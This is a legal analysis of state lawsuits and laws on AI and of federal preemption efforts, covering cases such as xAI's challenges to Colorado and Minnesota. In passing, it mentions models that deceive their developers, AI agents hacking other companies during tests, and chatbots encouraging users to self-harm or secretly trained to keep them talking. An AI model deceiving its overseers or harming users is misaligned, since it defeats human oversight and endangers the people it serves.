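Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, which make or strongly influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including cases where a protected group got worse results without anyone intending it. Developers also had to disclose how they trained a system and what discrimination its intended uses might cause. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

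Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and attorney general, Phil Weiser, had reservations about the state's AI Act, and the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April, bringing six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). The company argued that the act compelled speech, was too vague, violated equal protection and regulated businesses outside Colorado (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

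On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. According to the law firm Proskauer, this was apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's AI executive order. The department relied only on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. It argued that a developer facing liability for unintended disparities would have to adjust its system by race or sex to avoid them, so the state was in effect requiring discrimination. It also objected that the act exempted systems used solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

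A court could accept the objection to the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force. The broader argument would have large consequences, because federal employment law has recognised liability for unintended disparities since 1971. It would also threaten Colorado's rules on insurers' algorithms, which also cover disproportionate results. The McCarran-Ferguson Act could not protect those rules, since Congress cannot excuse a state from the Equal Protection Clause. The argument does not obviously affect a suit over false safety claims.

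xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser soon asked the court together to pause the case. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction, which xAI would file later. A magistrate judge issued the order on 27 April. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) describes it as blocking enforcement, but the order followed from the parties' agreement. The judge did not find the act unconstitutional.

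On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that focuses on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the required rules in time, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The privacy group EPIC noted that the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, meaning the court would have no live dispute left to decide on them. The April order allowed xAI to revise its case within 28 days after the legislature acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

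xAI therefore avoided the act without winning any argument about it. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on legislators, but a working group that Polis had set up was already proposing a rewrite before xAI sued.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

Minnesota's law bars the owners of websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. The law applies if the altered image shows an intimate body part that the original did not, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the person pictured. A company can owe up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so 100 images could cost it $50 million. It can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing.

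Only one legislator voted against the bill. Lawmakers considered a study estimating that an AI image tool on a major social network produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them depicting children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) identifies the tool as Grok.

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It said the law was too broad because it had no exceptions for consent, art or political commentary. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," its lawyer told the judge, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. xAI also pointed out that its own rules already forbid users to nudify real people.

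In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that the law regulates what a tool can do and leaves people free to express the same idea by other means, such as editing a photo by hand. It cited a 2026 appeals court decision that computer code for 3D-printing guns was not expressive. It also argued that xAI could not rely on its users' speech rights while claiming to ban those users for the conduct at issue.

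The state's claim that the law is neutral about content is the weak point in this defence, because whether an image breaks the law depends on what it shows. If the courts agree with xAI about that, they will apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Minnesota could still win, since the federal appeals court now handling xAI's case applied strict scrutiny in 2014 and upheld a conviction for putting a child's face on a picture of adults having sex. The lack of an exception for consent is harder to defend, though the state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one.

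On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in a case it has not joined. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on the injunction. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal laws such as the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. It also warned that excessive state rules could hold back the AI industry. But going further than federal law does not by itself make a state law invalid, and a company can remove reported images and also prevent users from making them.

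On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request for an injunction. xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and he found that it had not shown irreparable harm. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". But he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*).

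On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a company's chances of winning before granting such an order, so it is a good sign for xAI, but nobody outside the court knows which argument persuaded the judges. Their eventual decision could also matter in Arkansas, Iowa and Nebraska, which are in the same circuit and are suing OpenAI. Those suits are in state courts, which may find the decision persuasive but do not have to follow it.

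### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The First Amendment limits lawsuits brought under general laws as well as those brought under statutes aimed at speech. A developer could therefore raise it as a defense to a claim over something its chatbot wrote, if the chatbot's output counts as speech.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a 14-year-old's suicide, was one of the first to directly address whether the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind a chatbot, is speech. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all of the mother's claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway disagreed. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which questioned whether a platform expresses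 anything when AI, rather than a person, decides what to remove. The same doubt applies to a chatbot, since nobody at the company chose or saw the sentence that the user read.

The free speech group FIRE (2025) urged Conway to let an appeals court review her order immediately. It argued that developers express themselves through how they train and adjust a model, and that users add their own expression through their prompts. FIRE also worried that if output had no protection at all, a state might be able to forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. That worry is reasonable, though users' right to receive information might prevent such a law even if developers had no speech rights in the output.

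The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court resolved the matter. Conway's order remains one trial judge's preliminary view. Minnesota cited it against xAI, but mainly for her conclusion that a chatbot app can be a product.

Even if chatbot output is protected speech, developers could still be liable for some of it, as human speakers can be for what they say. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a teenager who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, mostly by text message, and rejected her free speech defence. A developer whose chatbot did the same to a particular user would have a weak First Amendment argument.

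General information gets more protection. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its mushroom guide. ChatGPT's alleged explanation of how to operate a handgun looks more like the guide than the text messages. But a chatbot, unlike a book, can take into account what its user has just said.

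### When can a state require disclosure?

The First Amendment also limits a state's power to make companies say things. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule reasonably serves the state's purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Courts are usually much stricter about other compelled statements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought the law forced them to give opinions on controversial subjects.

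A state would run fairly little legal risk by requiring a developer to disclose when a security breach happened or which tests it ran on a model. Requiring the developer to announce that its product is dangerous would be riskier. The trade group NetChoice (2026) is challenging warnings that Minnesota requires on social media, and says in its complaint that a judge blocked a similar Colorado rule in 2025.

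xAI has also sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The trial judge denied a preliminary injunction, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit in April, Cooper and colleagues report. The appeal could affect the safety frameworks that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Both laws largely let a company choose its own words and report incidents to the state in private, so they should be easier to defend than the law in *X Corp.* Still, an assessment of catastrophic risk involves judgement, and a developer could argue that the subject is as controversial as hate speech.

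### Section 230 and who created the content

Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The statute also overrides inconsistent state law, so a company can use it as a defense when a state attorney general sues.

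The Section 230 defence depends on who created the harmful material. A forum is generally not liable for a defamatory post by a user, but it is liable for one by its own staff. A service can also lose protection by helping to make material unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site required users to state their sex and sexual orientation, then used the answers to filter listings. The appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect that part of the service.

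Generated text is a difficult case because it has several sources. A developer can argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. But the model's sentences usually appear in none of those sources, and the developer built the model. The words "in part" in Section 230 make it hard to say that the developer had no share in creating the result. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said much the same, though none of these remarks binds a court.

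The defence is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a website word for word or displays something another user wrote, such as the description of the Character.AI chatbot Emilie as a doctor. It makes little sense against a claim about a missing age check, because that claim does not depend on anyone else's words.

Combining Section 230 with the First Amendment is also risky for developers, because a company that tells the judge an answer is its own expression can hardly argue that someone else provided it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court denied Section 230 protection for TikTok's video recommendations because it treated them as TikTok's own speech. A chatbot developer can try to avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

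### What remains of the dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has done nothing, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bans states from favouring local businesses over competitors from elsewhere. The state suits against OpenAI do not obviously favour local businesses, because the laws behind them apply to local companies too.

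Companies used to argue for a broader rule, under which a state law was almost automatically invalid if its practical effect was to control business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers had to change their methods or stop selling to California. The Court upheld the law. A frontier developer therefore cannot defeat a state's rule merely by showing that it would have to change a product it sells nationwide.

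Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can still strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply this test, and some doubted that judges could weigh the welfare of pigs against farmers' costs. Weighing AI safety against the harm from delaying a model would be at least as hard.

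The Court also distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which four justices had objected to an Illinois law that could regulate share sales between people with no connection to Illinois. California's pork law applied only to meat sold in California. A state law that directly regulates dealings elsewhere could therefore still be struck down.

Ticong reports that by the time Frank ruled in xAI's dispute with Minnesota, the company said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added location-based controls. If a developer can change its chatbot's behaviour in one state, it will struggle to show that the state's rule burdens the whole country. But it cannot train a separate frontier model for each state at a reasonable cost.

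Congress can also permit states to burden interstate commerce, and it did so for insurance in the McCarran-Ferguson Act. This defence is therefore much less of a threat to commissioners who regulate insurers' use of AI than to attorneys general.

### Applying the defences to three kinds of case

The table shows how much each defence is likely to help a developer. The last column assumes that the state wants to restrict training in other states too.

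| Defence | False advertising about safety | Harmful chatbot answers | Order restricting training everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | Weak | Strong for general information, weak for urging a user to self-harm | Uncertain, but stronger if the order also blocks releases |
| Section 230 | Almost none | Doubtful if the model wrote the answer | Almost none |
| Dormant Commerce Clause | Weak | Weak if the order covers only users in the state | Strong |

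**False advertising.** The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, and a company is responsible for its own marketing. An order to stop making a false claim to a state's residents also does not restrict training or sales outside the state. The main dispute will be over which statements count as advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court treated Nike's public replies to critics of its factories as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. That reasoning could apply to OpenAI's published descriptions of its safeguards. An executive's prediction about the future of AI would be much harder to challenge in court.

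When a state sues over ChatGPT's harmful answers, a claim about missing parental controls avoids most of the argument over free speech. A claim that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss a subject raises that argument, because a judge would have to separate harmful discussion from legitimate uses, such as helping a novelist write about suicide. A court order against encouraging a user to kill himself is also easier to defend than a ban on all discussion of self-harm, which could also stop the chatbot from helping someone in distress.

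Florida's requested halt on training new models would apply mainly to work done in California, even if OpenAI never offered the resulting models to Floridians. It is therefore much closer to the Illinois law in *Edgar* than to the pork law in *Ross*. Texas's proposed order is legally safer because it would stop OpenAI only from releasing unreviewed models to Texans. California has the strongest position because an order to secure tests that OpenAI runs in San Francisco would regulate local conduct.

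A halt could also violate the First Amendment. xAI argued in Colorado that developing a model is a form of expression, but a court might treat training as a technical process. OpenAI would have a better argument if the order also prevented a release, because the order would suppress the model's lawful answers along with the harmful ones before anyone could read them.

Courts are very suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that Minnesota violated the Constitution by using a public nuisance law to shut down a newspaper that attacked local officials. OpenAI could cite *Near* against a broad order under the nuisance claims in Florida or California. The case would help much less against an order to keep AI agents from hacking other companies during tests, because breaking into a server is not speech.

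## Federal attempts to override state power over AI

Congress has passed no law that broadly overrides state regulation of AI, and the bills that would preempt state laws outright are still proposals. President Trump has signed an executive order against state AI laws, but it binds federal agencies, not the states. The Federal Trade Commission's statement on the subject is also still a proposal.

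### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that 50 sets of rules are hard for companies to follow, particularly start-ups, and that some state laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until then, he gave federal officials these tasks:

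| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| All agencies | Assess whether they can put similar conditions on discretionary grants | None |
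| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None |

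Much of this depends on the Commerce Department's list of state laws, which determines which states lose broadband money and when the FCC has to start its proceeding. Trump told the department to include, at a minimum, laws that require models to alter truthful output and laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are candidates for the second group because they require developers to publish safety frameworks.

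The order targets "State AI laws" but does not define the term. SB 53 is clearly one, but a consumer protection statute from the 1960s is not, so the order has little to do with most of the claims that 11 states have brought against OpenAI.

Trump exempted some subjects, including child safety, but only from the recommendation to Congress. The Justice Department's task force can still challenge a state's child safety law if it thinks the law is invalid.

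### Why an order cannot override state law

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. A president's instruction to his own officials is none of these. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither a statute nor a treaty gave the president that power.

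A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only where Congress has given it authority over the subject. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that the FCC could not override state rules on how telephone companies account for their equipment, because Congress had left that matter to the states. The FCC would have a harder case with AI models, because its authority covers communications by wire and radio, and a developer that trains a model in a data centre is not obviously engaged in either.

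The task force can't cancel a law either. It has to convince a judge to strike the law down, based on the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

The administration has more practical leverage through funding. The broadband condition concerns "non-deployment" funds, the part of a $42 billion programme that states would not spend on building networks. A state could keep its AI law and give up the money. It could also sue, since agencies generally can't add conditions to federal funding that Congress has not authorised. Trump acknowledged this limit by applying the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

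For other grants, the order suggests that a state could qualify without repealing its AI law if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while receiving the money. Such an agreement could protect a developer from SB 53 or the RAISE Act for years. But a governor's department would usually apply for the grant, while an elected attorney general enforces the law. Whether the department could bind the attorney general would depend on the state's constitution and statutes.

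### What the agencies have done

The Justice Department has supported xAI's suits against Colorado and Minnesota, but neither has produced a decision that a state AI law is invalid.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations, which have no legal force. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that they would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and stop states from regulating AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those on child protection, consumer protection and fraud.

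The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July, 16 weeks late. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission argues roughly that AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to answer accurately and do what the user wants. In the commission's view, a company therefore deceives its users if it secretly steers its model towards another goal, such as correcting what it considers historical injustices. The commission also reasons that obeying a state law does not excuse this deception, so the federal ban on deception preempts any state law that requires it.

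Ordinary hallucinations would not count, because the company did not intend them. A company could also avoid liability by telling users what it had done, if the disclosure was prominent and persistent enough to change what they expected.

That exception weakens the argument for preemption. Suppose a state law makes a developer liable if its hiring software disadvantages older applicants, and the developer adjusts the software's scores to prevent this. If the developer tells employers about the adjustment, it has complied with state law without deceiving anyone. State and federal law would conflict directly only if the state also banned the disclosure. Arnold & Porter points out that the commission could still argue that such laws are an obstacle to federal policy, because they push developers into changes that are hard to explain fully.

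The commission's main example has also changed. Trump's order criticised Colorado's original AI Act, but the state had already repealed it by the time the proposal came out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The commission argues that the replacement raises similar concerns because it may hold AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

Even a final statement would carry little legal weight. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Courts also decide for themselves whether a federal statute preempts state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let an injured patient sue a drug maker under state law, even though the Food and Drug Administration had declared such suits preempted. The Court objected, among other things, that the agency had not first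 asked the states for comments. The FTC, by contrast, voted 2–0 to seek comments (FTC, 2026), and the comment period closed on 31 July. The commission is not publicly known to have adopted a final version.

The proposal would barely affect the suits against OpenAI. An order to stop exaggerating ChatGPT's safety would not change the chatbot's answers. An order to stop ChatGPT from explaining how to use a handgun would suppress a truthful answer, but OpenAI could tell users it was complying. The proposal might help some attorneys general, because many state courts use the commission's interpretations as a guide. A state could argue that a developer deceived users by secretly training a chatbot to keep them talking, since that is also an undisclosed goal.

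### The bills in Congress

Congress first seriously considered a ban on state AI regulation in 2025. The table compares that proposal with the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would block | Those that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Those that "specifically" regulate the development of an AI model |
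| State laws it would save | Those seen as "facilitating" AI | Laws of general applicability, and laws on activities after deployment |
| Duration | Ten years, later cut to five in a compromise | Three years |
| Federal safety rules in return | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits |
| Outcome | Senate removed it, 99–1, in July 2025 | Sponsors released it for discussion |

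Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would also preserve "common law remedies", such as damages for negligence.

The draft would mainly displace laws written for frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that says the draft would preempt California's training data law, AB 2013, and part of a law on watermarks. The document says the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

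In return, attorneys general could ask to receive developers' incident reports and audits, and could seek injunctions, which SB 53 does not offer. The maximum federal fine would be $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that ignored its safety framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the lapse as a single violation.

The states would also lose some rules that the draft does not match. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would become 15 days in most cases, and its ownership disclosures would have no federal equivalent. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than SB 53's in one respect, because it does not require actual harm. But it leaves out models that deceive their developers, the part of SB 53's definition that came closest to covering the Hugging Face attack.

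The draft would also make licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. A person injured by such a model could still sue the developer, but not an auditor that had carelessly approved its safeguards. This is a significant exception to the promise to preserve common law remedies.

The sunset applies only to preemption. If the draft became law in 2027, states could enforce their own frontier laws again in 2030 while the federal duties continued. Developers would then have to comply with both, unless Congress extended the preemption.

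The main frontier bill in Congress grew out of this draft. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as part of their broader framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would establish federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was also referred to the science committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Even without an express ban on state rules, such a law would displace any that conflicted with it.

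In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require outside evaluators of models to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Some safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, so the leaked version is a poor guide to which state laws the company would want to preserve.

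None of these proposals is likely to become law quickly. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires and must be reintroduced. Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes. A deal would probably have to combine safety duties that Democrats want with enough preemption for the White House, roughly as the June draft does. Smith thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

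### Would a clause saving general laws protect the suits against OpenAI?

A UDAP law is plainly a law of general applicability, because it covers mattress sellers as well as AI companies. But a clause that exempts such laws from preemption may not protect every court order issued under them. If a judge used a general consumer law to stop a company from training a model, it is unclear whether the state would be enforcing a general law or regulating AI development.

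The wording of the June draft favours the states. The draft would stop them from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing any "law or regulation" that specifically regulates development. Congress used very similar words in a 1971 statute on boat safety. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after an unguarded propeller killed his wife. The Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that the boat statute preempted his claim, partly because "a law or regulation" most naturally means something a legislature or agency enacts, not a duty a court imposes under the common law.

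OpenAI would probably cite *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) to show that federal law can preempt even a general state law. Attorneys general had threatened to use their consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements, and the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted that use. But the airline statute preempted any state law "relating to" fares, which is much broader than a ban on laws that *specifically* regulate AI development.

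A saving clause also has limits. The federal car safety statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) expressly preserved common law claims, but the Supreme Court still rejected a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. If Congress let developers train models under a federally audited safety framework, OpenAI could similarly argue that a state judge may not forbid training that Congress allowed.

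The table applies these cases to what Florida and California want, assuming that the June draft became law.

| What the state wants | Does it restrict development? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Florida: stop misleading safety claims | No | Survives |
| Florida: keep minors off ChatGPT | No | Survives |
| Florida: make ChatGPT less human-like | Only if OpenAI must retrain the model | Probably survives |
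| Florida: halt new models until they have independent guardrails | Yes | Doubtful |
| California: penalties for false claims about monitoring | No | Survives |
| California: secure test environments | Yes | Probably survives |
| California: any claim that borrows a violation of SB 53 | SB 53 itself does | Probably fails |

The draft protects most of Florida's requests in two ways. They rest on general laws, and they concern a chatbot that OpenAI already offers to the public, which the draft separately lets states regulate. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that this second exception becomes uncertain when a law requires changes to how a developer trains or designs a model. Florida's request for a less human-like chatbot could raise that problem, although OpenAI might be able to comply by changing the instructions it gives the model.

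The halt order has only the first layer of protection. Florida could correctly say that its UDAP law does not specifically regulate AI, but the order itself would do nothing except regulate AI. The order would also clash directly with a federal system that lets developers build new models if they follow certain rules, so a judge who accepted Florida's reading of the saving clause could still find a conflict under *Geier*.

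California's suit is entirely about tests of experimental models, so the exception for deployed products helps it little. Bonta would have to rely on the clauses for general laws and common law remedies. Public nuisance should qualify under either, although California has written its version into a statute. An order to isolate dangerous tests is also easier to reconcile with a federal safety framework than a halt, because a developer can follow both the order and the framework. OpenAI's best argument would be that the judge had demanded different safeguards from those a federal auditor had approved.

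If Congress preempted SB 53, Bonta probably could not enforce the same duties through the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law. He left SB 53 off the cover of his complaint, so preemption would hurt his case less than one based on that law. He could also lose any SB 53 penalties not obtained before the federal law took effect, because the draft would bar states from enforcing such laws.

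Congress could avoid most of this litigation by adding one sentence. It could protect the suits fully by preserving general laws "and any remedy available under them". Or it could protect consumers but prevent a county judge from controlling frontier development by preserving those laws and barring state courts from enjoining the training of a model.

### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

State insurance rules have a protection that other state laws lack. In 1944, the Supreme Court held for the first time that Congress could regulate insurance as interstate commerce. The states feared that federal statutes written for other industries would displace their insurance laws. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which reverses the usual rule of preemption.

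Under the act, a federal statute gives way to a state insurance law if three things are true:

- The federal statute does not specifically relate to the business of insurance.
- The state enacted its law "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance".
- Applying the federal statute would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law.

In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), Florida lost on the first condition. A federal statute let national banks in small towns sell insurance, which Florida prohibited, and the Supreme Court held that the statute specifically related to insurance. In *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), an insurer lost on the third condition. Its customers had sued under a federal racketeering law, and the Court let the suit continue because it did not interfere with Nevada's insurance rules.

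The second condition matters most for AI. The core of the insurance business is the relationship between an insurer and its policyholders: what a policy covers, what it costs and whether the insurer pays. A state rule on AI exclusions falls easily within that core, as does Colorado's ban on algorithms that unfairly discriminate in insurance. The proposed 2025 moratorium covered "automated decision systems" in general, so it might have blocked Colorado's ban if it had passed. The McCarran-Ferguson Act would probably have saved the ban, as long as the moratorium did not mention insurance.

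State rules on an insurer's suppliers are less secure against federal override. In *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), an insurer had agreed with pharmacies on the price of drugs for its policyholders. The Supreme Court held that these agreements were ordinary purchases that lowered the insurer's costs, not the "business of insurance". A contract to buy an AI model looks similar. But that case concerned an antitrust exemption, and the Court later gave more room to state laws that protect policyholders. A state that told insurers not to use an unregistered vendor's model would have a reasonable claim to protection, though the claim would be weaker if the state imposed duties directly on the vendor.

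A law about how a developer trains or tests its models is very unlikely to count as insurance regulation, even if an insurance regulator enforces it. New York's RAISE Act, for example, is meant to prevent catastrophes, not to protect policyholders. A law that required developers to buy liability insurance probably wouldn't count either, because it would regulate the conduct of developers, who are the customers, more than that of insurers.

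The McCarran-Ferguson Act also weakens the FTC's preemption theory for insurance, because it applies the Federal Trade Commission Act to the insurance business only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". Where a state already regulates how insurers use algorithms, the FTC would struggle to argue that its general ban on deception overrides those rules. The FTC could still pursue a developer that misled an insurer about its model.

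Congress can remove this protection by mentioning insurance in a preemption statute. Insurance commissioners have little reason to worry about the June draft, because it covers only model development and insurers mostly use models made by others.

### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of preemption rightly point out that a developer trains one frontier model for the whole country, so the strictest state, or the strictest of the 11 courts hearing suits against OpenAI, can in effect set the rule for everyone. The federal government also has advantages that states lack, such as classified intelligence about foreign hackers and the ability to negotiate with other countries.

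The complaint about 50 different rules is weaker, at least for frontier safety. Only three states have enacted detailed frontier laws, and these are largely copies of one another. Their heaviest duties apply only to large companies, so the laws hardly threaten the start-ups that Trump mentioned. Most of the safety rules in the June draft come from these state laws.

Some experts support a federal law but object to how much the June draft would preempt. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but concluded that Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake" because states could no longer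 respond to new harms when Congress failed to act.

Attorneys general of both parties have made similar arguments. In May 2025, 40 of them urged Congress to reject the moratorium, objecting that it would remove state protections without putting any federal rules in their place. In November 2025, 36 signed another letter after some members of Congress tried to revive the moratorium. The June draft partly addresses their objection by including federal safety rules and letting states help enforce them. But AI could change a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in training would have to wait for Congress to act.

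State attorneys general can oppose preemption and still support federal regulation. On 24 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James and her counterparts in 23 other states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" for AI. They wrote that they were using existing state laws against frontier developers, but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters" (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). They wanted federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation on the pace of AI development, neither of which a state can provide on its own.

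Of the 11 states that have sued OpenAI, only Arizona and California signed that letter. The other nine, including Florida and Texas, have Republican attorneys general. A preemption law broad enough to stop their suits would therefore override officials from the president's party.

Congress could satisfy many of the attorneys general by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, as it often does in consumer and environmental law. Developers would get a common set of basic duties, but not the single set of rules they want. There is a strong case for letting a federal authority make the final decision on matters that affect the whole country, such as whether a company may train a particular model, provided that Congress first creates an authority with the power to refuse.
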